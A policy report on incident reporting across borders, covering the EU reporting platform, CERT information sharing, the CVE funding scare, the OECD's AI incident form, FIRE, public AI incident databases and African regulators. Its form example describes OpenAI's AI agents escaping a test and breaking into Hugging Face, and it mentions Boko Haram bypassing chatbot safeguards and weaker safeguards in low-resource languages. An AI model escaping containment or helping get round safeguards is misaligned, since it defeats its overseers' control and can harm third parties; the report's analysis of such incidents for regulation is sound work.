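The reporting platform was still not live in late June, according to *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. On 4 September, ENISA published the list of national teams that would receive the reports. It published the platform's web address on 10 September, the day before the reporting duty began, so companies could not rehearse on the live system (cyberresilienceact.eu).

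ComplexDiscovery described other faults shortly before the launch. Companies could not connect their own systems to the platform, so someone had to fill in a form by hand under deadline. The platform did not accept voluntary reports, which excludes much of the information an early-warning system should collect. ENISA advised waiting if the platform was down.

ENISA also disclosed that the platform's 72-hour counter could show a report as overdue too early. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* suggests a possible cause, because it gives the second deadline both as 48 hours after the early warning and as 72 hours after the company became aware. These match only if the company waits the full 24 hours before sending its warning. If it sent the warning after two hours, the first method would put the deadline 50 hours after it became aware, 22 hours earlier than the second. The fault matters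 less for now because fines for late reports appear to start only in December 2027.

A report doesn't automatically reach everyone who needs it. It goes first to the team in the country where the manufacturer has its main base. That team is supposed to forward it to the other countries where the product is on sale, and has to forward final reports by hand. It can also hold a report back on security grounds, such as an ongoing embargo, under rules linked from the European Commission's *CRA reporting* page. The smallest countries have few large manufacturers, so they will mostly depend on other countries' teams to forward reports.

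More than 50 security experts objected to the early warnings in an open letter in 2023. They argued that a collection of unfixed flaws, shared among dozens of government bodies, would tempt hackers and that governments might use it for surveillance. They wanted manufacturers to report only after a fix was available. The objection is serious, though the power to hold reports back partly addresses it. But the Act covers only flaws that attackers are already using, and waiting for a fix would leave other countries' teams unable to warn anyone. The objection would be stronger for an AI hub that collected untested ways of getting models to help build weapons. Such a hub should probably circulate a description of the problem but not the working method.

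### Whether people report, and whether teams share

INTERPOL surveyed 49 African countries about cybercrime in 2025, and 36 replied. The *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) says 89% of those that replied described under-reporting as a pervasive challenge. The reasons they gave included having no formal way to report, fear for the victim's reputation, a lack of forensic skills, and uncertainty about what the law requires. The survey measures opinion, so it can't show what share of attacks goes unreported, but the reasons are plausible and a regulator could address most of them.

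According to INTERPOL, only Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius require victims to disclose an attack within 72 hours, and Ghana requires it within 24. But INTERPOL took these figures from a guide to data protection law, which normally covers leaks of personal data and not every kind of attack. A ransomware attack that shuts down a power company without exposing anyone's data might not be reportable under such laws. South Africa's data protection act also requires notice "as soon as reasonably possible", not within a set number of hours.

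Security software can count attacks that nobody reports, but only where it is running. South Africa accounted for 92% of the ransomware detections that the security company TrendAI recorded in Africa. The country has many computers worth attacking, but the figure may also reflect where TrendAI's products are installed. INTERPOL suspects that Central Africa's low figures reflect under-reporting.

Cooperation between countries is also uneven. INTERPOL rates coordination between response teams as high in East Africa, moderate in West Africa, mixed in Southern Africa and underdeveloped in Central Africa. But the chart behind these ratings shows how well police work with response teams, not how well the teams work with each other, and only 56% of East African countries answered the survey. Better evidence is that 89% of respondents named cross-border cooperation as the biggest barrier to successful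 investigations. INTERPOL recommends a single African portal for reporting cybercrime, connected to the national teams.

Even a team that has information may not share it. Using interviews and written answers from 12 national teams and several international bodies, Dominioni and Hinkel found that lack of trust was a problem everywhere. Some teams share only in exchange for something, or answer a request for help only once the attack has begun to spread to their own country. Staff turnover makes this worse, because trust is often between two people and is lost when one of them changes jobs.

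Economists have an explanation for members who take information without giving any. *Sharing information on computer systems security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that could pool what they knew. Sharing could make all of them safer for less money, but each did better by using the others' information and withholding its own. Suppose an authority takes one day to write up an incident, and the report saves each of 19 other authorities a tenth of a day. The others save 1.9 days in total, but the authority that wrote the report saves nothing. If all twenty write one report each, each comes out 0.9 days ahead. An authority that writes nothing while the others still write theirs comes out 1.9 days ahead.

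American experience fits the model. The US government runs a free service that automatically distributes signs of attack, such as malicious internet addresses. In 2018 Nextgov, a news site, reported that about 190 companies and other bodies outside the federal government were receiving the data and only six were sending any. Some of the others may have had nothing new to send, or their lawyers may have advised against sharing. The Homeland Security department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of items shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing.

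FIRST's rules in 2009 allowed it to revoke membership for a lack of cooperation or a failure to contribute. In the example above, the threat of expulsion would make it worthwhile to write the report. But an AI network would do better to save expulsion for members who leak information. A silent member does the others little harm, since they can use the information as well as before, and a small country may be silent because it has seen no incidents or has nobody to write them up. Expelling it would leave its people unprotected and lose any report it might have sent later. To encourage reports, the network should make reporting quick and reply to each one. Financial authorities have tried to cut the work by designing a common form.

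### The CVE funding scare of April 2025

The CVE programme, which gives software flaws shared numbers, depended on one contract. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme with money from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that the funding would run out the next day. It expected damage to national vulnerability databases, security products and emergency response if the service stopped. CISA extended the contract that night for 11 months.

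No lapse occurred, so its effect has to be estimated. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that FIRST's median forecast for 2026 is 59,427 new CVE numbers, or about 160 a day. VulnCheck, a security company, had reserved 1,000 numbers in case the programme stopped, enough for about six days of worldwide use at that rate. After that, vendors and national teams would have had to invent their own names and work out which ones referred to the same flaw. Large companies could have hired people to do this, which a national team with five staff could not have afforded.

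The scare also led people to build alternatives. Members of the CVE board announced a foundation to take over the programme and find other funders. The EU opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025, and Luxembourg's response team started a numbering system that doesn't depend on any central office. These alternatives make a sudden collapse less dangerous, but if their numbering diverges, they could bring back the confusion CVE was created to end. A single set of numbers would be safer, with several governments paying for it and complete copies of the list in more than one country. An AI hub could arrange this cheaply at the start, before its members depend on it.

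## Common report formats and public AI incident databases

AI regulators have no shared system for numbering incidents like the one for software flaws. Since February 2025 they have had a common reporting form, which the OECD designed before most countries had begun to collect reports, but few authorities appear to use it yet. Most public information about AI incidents comes from two databases that rely mainly on press reports.

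### The OECD's common form

To design the form, Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible fields from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the OECD's portal for product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that filled gaps. The resulting 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, fall into eight groups.

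| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields | What an analyst can do with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date; country; system name and version; developer or deployer | Check the source and look for other reports about the same product |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone misused the system | Decide what to read first, and separate misuse from malfunction |
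| People and planet | None | Who suffered the harm; effects on human rights; related OECD AI principles | Pass the report to an equality body or a data protection authority |
| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment | Find the right sector regulator and judge roughly how many others are exposed |
| Data and input | None | Link to the training data | Look for the same fault in products trained on the same data |
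| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems | Judge whether the fault lies in the model and whether anyone could withdraw it |
| Task and output | None | Task; degree of autonomy | Compare the system with others that do the same job |
| Other information | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else | Test a local copy for the same fault |

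Anyone may fill in the form, including people the system has harmed. Many answers come from fixed lists, so analysts can count them. The options for how the system relates to the incident include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error.

The mandatory fields don't include the name of the system, the date or the country. An analyst with only the mandatory answers could judge how serious an incident was, but would learn which product had failed only if the description mentioned it. It makes sense not to require the system's name from everyone, since a rejected job applicant doesn't know what software ranked her application and shouldn't have to find out before she complains. But the software's provider does know, and Perset and colleagues let authorities make more fields mandatory. A sensible national version would therefore require companies to name the system and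 version but leave those fields optional for the public.

The form also lacks a separate field for the model inside a product, so analysts can't easily connect reports about different products that use the same model. Adding one would fix this, though a hospital might have to ask its supplier which model a product uses.

### The form applied to the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's report on its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might have looked like this. Some of the answers are debatable.

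| Field | Answer | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI agents escape a test and break into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Relation of the AI system to the incident | Direct cause | Yes |
| Who is reporting | An employee of the organisation that developed the system | Yes |
| Severity | Incident | Yes |
| Type of harm | Economic or property | Yes |
| Date of first known occurrence | 26 May 2026, the first unauthorised internet access | No |
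| Country | The United States, and perhaps others | No |
| System and version | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model | No |
| Amount of harm | Hugging Face and at least five other services affected; nobody injured | No |
| Breadth of deployment | "Other": an internal test | No |
| Degree of autonomy | High, with no human in the loop | No |
| Steps to reproduce | Withheld for security reasons | No |

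The form suits the breach reasonably well. Unlike the EU's and California's reporting duties, it doesn't depend on whether the model was on the market or how many people it injured. A regulator could also have used it in late May, when the agents had reached the internet but harmed nobody, by choosing "hazard" or "serious hazard" as the severity. However, the form makes the date and the model's name optional, though these would be the most useful answers for an authority in another country.

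Software can fill in the same fields from news stories, but the results are less informative. On 4 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* added an entry on the European Commission's preparations for formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over such break-ins. Its software listed the type of harm as "other" and left the country blank.

The OECD has encouraged national authorities to test the form, but so far its clearest user is the OECD itself, whose monitor uses many of the fields. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits the framework with starting work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards organisation, and ISO, its worldwide counterpart. Such standards could matter more than the form because they would give companies a reason to build the fields into their own software.

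### FIRE, a common form for financial authorities

If every country designs its own incident form, AI providers will have a problem that banks already have. A bank that operates in ten countries may have to describe the same computer failure to ten authorities in ten ways. National approaches to incident reporting developed independently (BIS, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)*, 2026). In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, finalised a common format. It expects the format to reduce the burden on companies that report in several jurisdictions and improve communication among authorities (FSB, 2025).

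| | OECD framework | FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | Financial institutions |
| What they report | AI incidents and hazards | Operational incidents, including cyberattacks |
| Number of fields | 29 | 87 |
| Mandatory or essential fields | 7 | 19 in the first report, 33 in the second, 48 in the last |
| Legal force | None | None |

The counts for FIRE come from *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange*, an unofficial online guide to the final report. The rising number of essential fields is the feature most worth copying, because it lets a bank in the middle of an outage send 19 facts immediately and explain the cause later. The OECD's form, by contrast, doesn't distinguish between a first report and a final one.

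The FSB also provides FIRE in machine-readable form. Its *Information Exchange* page has a data model, validation rules to catch faulty entries, and a version in XBRL, a standard computer language for business reports. A small authority could therefore load reports directly into a database without paying someone to retype them.

National regulators may adopt FIRE in full, in part or not at all (A&O Shearman, *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework*, 2025). The best evidence of uptake comes from Britain, where the Bank of England designed a proposed template to work with FIRE as far as possible. GFMA (2024), a trade association for large financial firms, welcomed the format but expected wide adoption to be difficult and slow. It wrote that until authorities adopt FIRE, companies will still make separate reports and can use the format only as a common reference.

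Financial authorities have worked together for decades and supervise many of the same banks. If they need years to adopt a shared form, AI authorities, some of which don't exist yet, will probably need longer.

Even banks would still need an AI form alongside FIRE. An AI failure that halted payments would fit FIRE well, but a credit model that ran smoothly while wrongly rejecting one group of applicants probably would not count as an operational incident.

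### A monitor that reads the news

The OECD's monitor relies on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next:

1. A small language model discards AI stories that don't seem to involve harm or a risk of harm, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
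2. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
3. Another model writes a summary and fills in fields such as country, industry and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
4. The software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and the model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

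The monitor includes roughly 10 or 30 of about 1,000 AI events a day; the methodology gives both figures. The total was about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026.

That count includes entries that aren't harms. Of 17 entries from 4 and 5 December, the monitor classed 11 as hazards. Three of these were public warnings about AI, from the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Bill Gates. A regulator can't investigate such warnings. Another hazard concerned a $10 million fund to protect cryptocurrencies.

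The classification can also depart from the OECD's own definitions. In Taiwan, a scammer used AI-generated photographs to court an 81-year-old man and ask him for money, but bank staff and the police stopped the payment. The OECD defines such a near miss as a hazard, but the monitor recorded it as an incident.

The monitor also sometimes fails to group articles about the same event. On 4 December it had two entries for a fall in the price of Bitcoin below $50,000 amid fears that AI would break its encryption. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software will probably treat later articles as a separate event. A long-running scandal can therefore produce several entries.

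The monitor is still useful because a small authority can search it for free and find cases from countries whose newspapers its staff can't read. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, and to let people submit reports using the common form, which would be the form's first large test. The submission process was still in development, according to the methodology.

### The AI Incident Database and its missing partners

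The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public, and editors decide which to include. Most reports are published accounts, typically news stories, and one incident can have several reports. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, ending with incident 1618. That is fewer than two a day, far below the monitor's rate, because people choose the cases, which also makes the entries easier to trust.

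Sean McGregor, who began the work in 2018, hoped that companies and governments would collect incidents themselves and share them, rather than leave the work to one organisation. "Eight years in", he writes, such a federation has not developed as he hoped.

McGregor attributes companies' reluctance mainly to liability. A company that writes down what its product did wrong, and why, may have to hand the document to someone who is suing it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Companies still keep complaints, bug reports and lists of flaws, which contain much of the same information, but avoid calling them records of harm.

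McGregor's explanation for governments is political. Officials have long collected reports of security flaws, and companies accept this because everyone gains when the flaws are fixed. Records of harm can make powerful companies liable for damages, so those companies have more reason to fight government collection. McGregor points out that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission struggled to win the power to publish data on dangerous products, and that opponents still contest that power. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and create a path towards federal reporting.

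McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and expand later. This is practical, since most countries already have an emergency response team that could take the reports. But governments might never expand the registry beyond security incidents. It would then include the Hugging Face breach but not a hiring tool that rejects mothers, and the people such tools harm have less influence than companies worried about hackers.

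He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That may well make products safer, but the authorities would learn nothing from it. They would still need companies to have a legal duty to report, a safe harbour, or both.

### How press coverage distorts the counts

Both databases record incidents that journalists noticed. AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that such a record always covers only a fraction of incidents. It adds that frauds using deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people, are prominent in the database because they are prominent in the news. Non-English reporting matters particularly for these frauds because scammers often imitate someone who is trusted in one country.

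Official data on self-driving cars suggest how large the distortion can be. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the database with collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. Missing most collisions would matter less if the two counts rose and fell together, but their correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for late reporting didn't improve the correlation much.

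Press coverage can also be based indirectly on earlier press coverage. Early in 2026 the database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The blog post was informal and drew largely on press reports, so a regulator who read both might have thought that two independent sources agreed.

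Measuring incidents as a share of AI news corrects for growth in AI coverage overall. In January 2026 the monitor's developers reported that incidents were increasing but that their rate per AI news event was stable (OECD (2026)). By December, according to the monitor's front page, incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. This gives some reassurance that the rising totals don't prove AI is becoming more dangerous, but it isn't evidence that AI is becoming safer, because the share also falls when newspapers publish more stories on other AI topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

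In February, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It found that some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others drew attention only intermittently. A theme's share can shrink even when its number of cases grows. If privacy cases rose from 100 in 1,000 to 150 in 3,000, their share would fall from 10% to 5%.

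### Is a type of harm spreading, or only the technology?

Abraham and colleagues wanted to give governments something more useful than a count. Health officials faced with incomplete data on an epidemic often describe which phase it has reached, and the researchers adapted this idea to AI. They propose six phases for each type of incident:

- no known cases
- rare cases
- rapid expansion, with incidents growing faster than use of the technology
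- a persistently high level that nobody has managed to reduce
- a persistent level that safeguards have reduced
- rare cases, with safeguards working

A regulator could choose its response based on the phase, for example by only watching for news about a rare harm but sending investigators when a harm is expanding rapidly.

To identify the phase, the researchers first correct for late reports. This correction is large for self-driving cars because the average report arrived 170 days after the event. They then divide the incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven, and adjust for public attention using Google searches where needed. Finally, they use statistical software to look for points where the level or trend changes.

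The method largely failed its best test. Abraham and colleagues applied it to 75 self-driving incidents from the database, and separately to California's collision reports. It assigned the two sources the same phase in 15.3% of the 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in 46 of those months, but even in the other 39 the phases matched only 13 times.

The monthly number of incidents in the database was flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles, calculated from official mileage, appeared to decline. The decline could have been due to chance, but a regulator looking only at the raw count wouldn't have seen it.

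Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should determine the phase, with the statistics as one input. By reading the reports, they could identify when Waymo's cars first appeared in the database, when its rival Cruise expanded in California, and when Cruise left the market. These events explained much of the change in risk. However, the researchers already had the official figures, so this wasn't a blind test.

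Deepfakes were harder to assess because nobody counts how many people make them. The researchers estimated use from the popularity of eight free programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In 296 incidents, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. The date held up when they varied their assumptions, but the phase was less certain. The standard rules classed deepfakes as a harm that safeguards had reduced. The researchers overruled that classification because they knew of no measure that had fundamentally reduced the problem. A government that followed the software's classification would have relaxed when the experts thought it should act.

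A small regulator would lack the experts and the usage figures needed to calculate incident rates. California has mileage figures because it requires companies to report them as a condition of testing. Another authority could attach a similar condition to any AI product it licenses, but most AI products don't need a licence. Experts are easier to share, since one panel could determine phases for many countries as long as it knew where local use differed.

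### Does the system harm one group more than others?

Discrimination like that of the hiring tool shows up only in combined figures. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test complaints for it. The test compares a group's share of the reports about a system with its share of the people who use the system or are assessed by it. The analyst can repeat the test after every new report and still keep the overall risk of a false alarm within a chosen limit.

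In the simpler of two versions, the alarm sounds when the number of reports from a group reaches

t × β × p + ½ × √(2.07 × t × ln(g × (2 + log₂ t)² ÷ α))

Here t is the number of reports so far, p is the group's share of users, and g is the number of groups being tested. The analyst chooses β, the degree of over-representation considered worrying, and α, the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. The first part of the formula is the number of reports that would just reach the worrying level. The second is a margin for chance, which shrinks relative to the total as reports accumulate.

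Suppose 20% of the applicants a hiring tool assesses are mothers. An analyst tests ten groups, sets β at 1.2 and accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm.

| Reports so far | Reports from mothers needed for an alarm | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23 | 58% |
| 100 | 46 | 46% |
| 600 | 199 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 311 | 31% |

If six countries each have 100 reports, 35 of them from mothers, no country has enough on its own to raise an alarm, but together they have 210 out of 600, which is enough.

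The test measures who reports, and some groups may report harm more readily than others. Dai and colleagues show that a group's true risk, relative to the average, is at least β ÷ b, where b is how much more readily the group reports a given amount of harm. If mothers were 20% more likely than average to report, an alarm at β = 1.2 would be consistent with no discrimination. The analyst would need to raise β and wait for more reports.

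Dai and colleagues tried their methods on US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. A second version of the test treats each report as a bet and raises an alarm when the imaginary winnings grow too large. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, and would have done so by 23 March 2021. The result is impressive but benefits from hindsight, since someone first had to suspect heart inflammation.

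Their other trial used real mortgage decisions from 2019 and simulated complaints. With β at 1.2, the second version raised its first alarm after 403 to 638 reports on average, depending on who complained. The first group it flagged was generally the right kind. On average, lenders had turned down financially healthy applicants from that group at least 65% more often than applicants overall. With β at 1.8, the first alarm took between 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

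Few small regulators will receive hundreds of complaints about one AI system, and the public databases can't supply enough reports because their events are spread across many systems. The regulator also needs to know who uses the system, which the provider or deployer would have to disclose. Finally, each report must include the personal characteristics being tested. The OECD's form distinguishes children but has no field for sex, age or ethnicity. Without such a field, even a large pool of reports couldn't show that a hiring tool rejects mothers.

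### Do two reports describe the same incident?

Editors at the AI Incident Database match new reports to known incidents by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tests software that suggests the match. The software converts the title and description of each report into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and does the same for every known incident. It then ranks the incidents by similarity to the report, so an editor needs to read only the first few.

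Simple word searches can miss reports of the same incident, as one of the database's oldest cases shows. At an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. A person sees at once that two news reports describe this accident, although one blamed an "automated machine" and led with the 54 workers who needed treatment, while the other blamed a robot and led with the 24 in hospital.

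Russo and colleagues used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, keeping 475 reports for the final test. The best model placed the correct incident among its first three suggestions 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard keyword search. With titles alone, the figure fell to 77%, so a form that allows very short descriptions would make matching worse. The model's accuracy was between 88% and 95% when it was trained on reports in the order they arrived.

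This is the only one of the three methods a small regulator could use almost immediately. The model is free, and it ran on a computer with an ordinary gaming graphics card. But every report in the test had a correct match, so the results don't show how well the software would recognise a new type of incident. Two news stories about bear repellent in a warehouse are also much easier to match than two complaints, one in Greek and one in Thai, about different products that use the same faulty AI model.

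Human editors also struggle to connect related reports. An investment fraud known as Quantum AI began around 2020 and has operated in many countries. In 2025, editors were still linking scattered reports about it under a single incident number (AI Incident Database (2025)).

Regulators could make companies do some of the matching. Gomez and colleagues point to DORA, an EU law on the financial sector's computer systems, whose detailed rules require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. They propose a similar rule for AI, under which many small failures with the same cause could together qualify as serious. As with the hiring tool, the provider is best placed to combine the incidents but has a reason not to, because the combined incident might cross a reporting threshold that the separate ones did not.

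Some harms, such as a gradual effect of chatbots on users' mental health, don't occur as separate incidents. For these, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track losses from fraud and issue an alert when the rate exceeds a set limit. AI companies already publish a few such figures, but in incompatible categories, so nobody can combine OpenAI's estimate of users with mental health risk factors with Anthropic's measure of how often conversations with its model Claude could severely "disempower" the user. A common format for AI harms would need to cover rates as well as events, and a small country would probably depend on a larger one to make the companies use it.

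## AI incident reporting in countries that import their AI: Africa and India

Most countries import their most capable AI models, so they can't license the developers or inspect the models before release. They could still require companies to report failures, but few do. In India and most of Africa, if a report about a faulty AI system reaches a regulator at all, that regulator's main job is something else.

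### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in twenty jurisdictions that influence how people use AI but host no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes the EU, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. In June and July 2026, five researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses, and reporting serious incidents. They coded who has to act, whether the provision is binding, and the consequences of not complying. When a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

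Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Reporting is the subject the researchers most often found missing. Eight jurisdictions have no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have such a duty only because EU law applies there.

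Most existing reporting duties are incomplete. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. Outside EU law, no provider in the sample has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

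Every reporting duty also covers only what one organisation controls. A provider reports on its own model, a deployer on its own use of a system, and a platform on its own service, and no rule requires anyone to combine the reports. If the same fault appears in several companies' models, or harms the same people through several products, no authority is responsible for noticing. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on a March 2026 essay by Malonza about automation in the Global South, add that the countries least able to combine reports are also the least able to cope with a failure. For instance, a hospital that has replaced its clerks with software may have nobody to take over when the software fails.

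These figures describe written rules, and practice can differ. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it isn't law. The mapping also includes only rules aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks. It excludes a data breach law that happens to apply to a chatbot, for example, so some of the eight jurisdictions probably receive reports of AI failures under other laws.

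### Why African incidents go unrecorded

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, over a sixth of the world's population. Some of the gap probably reflects fewer incidents, since a smaller share of Africans are online, but without figures on AI use nobody can tell how much.

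Iradukunda, a researcher at the ILINA Program, which studies AI governance in the Global South, thinks many AI harms in Africa never become public because so little monitoring takes place there. She doesn't blame the databases. The AI Incident Database already searches African news outlets and fact-checking services, which may be why its African share is three times the monitor's. Most of the African entries are about deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are easier to discover than, say, a welfare system that wrongly rejects claims.

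She wants African governments to pay for national monitoring, and she wants journalists, researchers and civil society groups to document incidents and submit them to the database. She also wants governments to share what they learn through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI testing bodies to which Kenya belongs, and through agreements with the EU's AI Office.

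Iradukunda's best argument for outside funding is that other regions would benefit. A July 2026 report described how Boko Haram, an armed group active around Lake Chad, had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to get help planning attacks and designing weapons. These chatbots are available almost everywhere, so a method that works in Nigeria will probably work in other countries. That is also a reason to keep the details out of a public database, and she leaves open who should hold reports too sensitive to publish.

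A government isn't always a suitable recipient of incident reports either. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) describes how networks of accounts used AI-generated images to promote the Kenyan government's side during protests against new taxes in 2024. It also reports that Kenya's human rights commission has recorded 82 detentions since June 2024. Someone who discovers that one ministry is misusing AI may be afraid to tell another. An independent national authority would help, as would a regional body that accepted reports directly from the public.

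### Failures that a provider's home regulator would miss

Machine translation has rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides", according to a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) uses this example to show that a model can pass every safety test in the country where it was developed and still do harm abroad. Such errors are most likely in languages that developers have neglected, and a regulator in California has little reason to check medical instructions in Luo, a language of western Kenya.

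Patients are unlikely to report these errors, because someone who needs a translation usually can't compare it with the original. If a tool gets one medical sentence in 50 dangerously wrong, a nurse who reads both languages would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such error by checking 150 sentences, which might take her a day or two. Waiting for patients to be harmed and complain could take years. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages. But tests find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to look for, so regulators would still need reports.

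Safeguards can also fail in particular languages. Iradukunda cites research showing that models are more likely to help with harmful tasks, such as building a bomb or committing fraud, when asked in languages for which developers have little data. Many speakers of these languages live outside Africa, so a weakness that an African authority discovers could also matter in London or Paris.

Other failures depend on how people live and work. Orembo mentions credit-scoring systems that exclude informal workers. Such a system may look accurate where nearly everyone has a payslip, but in Nairobi it could reject a market trader for having no formal record of her income, even if she repays every loan.

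Orembo calls these deployment risks, as distinct from risks that come from a model's capabilities. The distinction is useful but not always clear. The provider could correct the translation error for everyone because the fault is in the model, but the lender may have to fix the credit score. A report should therefore name the provider, the deployer and the language in use. The OECD's common form has a field for country but not for language, so an African version should add one.

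### Who could take a report in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

None of the three countries has a law specifically on AI, but each has regulators that could take some reports.

| Country | Some bodies that could take a report now | Draft law or policy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The data protection commissioner, the Communications Authority, the central bank | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | A Senate committee has recommended dropping it |
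| Nigeria | The data protection commission, the communications and consumer regulators, the central bank | National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025 | In committee at the end of July 2026 |
| South Africa | The Information Regulator, the medicines regulator for medical devices, the financial regulators | Draft National AI Policy | The government withdrew it in April 2026 |

Data protection law in all three countries gives people some protection against decisions that software makes alone, so someone refused a loan by software could complain to the data protection authority. All three also have emergency response teams for cyberattacks, which can work with other African teams through AfricaCERT. But if a translation tool gives a patient the wrong instructions without anyone attacking it or leaking data, no authority is clearly responsible. A medicines regulator might record a medication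 error without asking which model produced the instructions.

Kenya came closest to creating a single recipient. A bill that the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) dates to February 2026 would have set up an independent AI commissioner. According to a clause-by-clause commentary by the law firm Oraro, the commissioner would have investigated complaints about harms such as discrimination, monitored systems already on the market, and kept a public register of high-risk systems. The commissioner could also have delegated powers to existing regulators, so a small office might have left hospitals or banks to those that already inspect them.

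It is less clear whether the bill would have required companies to report individual incidents. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (2026), a University of Nairobi analysis, describes annual compliance reports to the commissioner, which would usually arrive too late to serve as warnings. Schwab and colleagues say in their discussion that the bill imposes incident reporting duties, but in their data Kenya's only reporting provision is in its 2025 national AI strategy. In that strategy, Kenya promised a reporting channel that it has yet to establish.

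The bill would also have barred the commissioner and staff from disclosing any information they obtained under the law "unless with lawful authority". Oraro warns that this could prevent the office from publishing even its annual reports, and suggests limiting the ban to confidential information. The ban could also have made an official reluctant to send a report to Uganda, although the bill elsewhere allowed the commissioner to work with international bodies. One sentence explicitly allowing the commissioner to share reports with foreign regulators would have settled the question.

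The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October. It considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, according to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026). Fines could have reached 5 million shillings or a percentage of turnover, and some offences carried up to two years in prison. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee wants legislation to wait for a national policy. The government had opened a consultation on a draft policy in July, according to *Kenya* (allAfrica, 2026).

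The committee's concern was reasonable, since most Kenyan AI companies are start-ups that adapt freely available tools and have little money for lawyers. But a simple duty to report serious incidents would burden them far less than registration, audits and criminal liability. A bill limited to reporting might have met less opposition.

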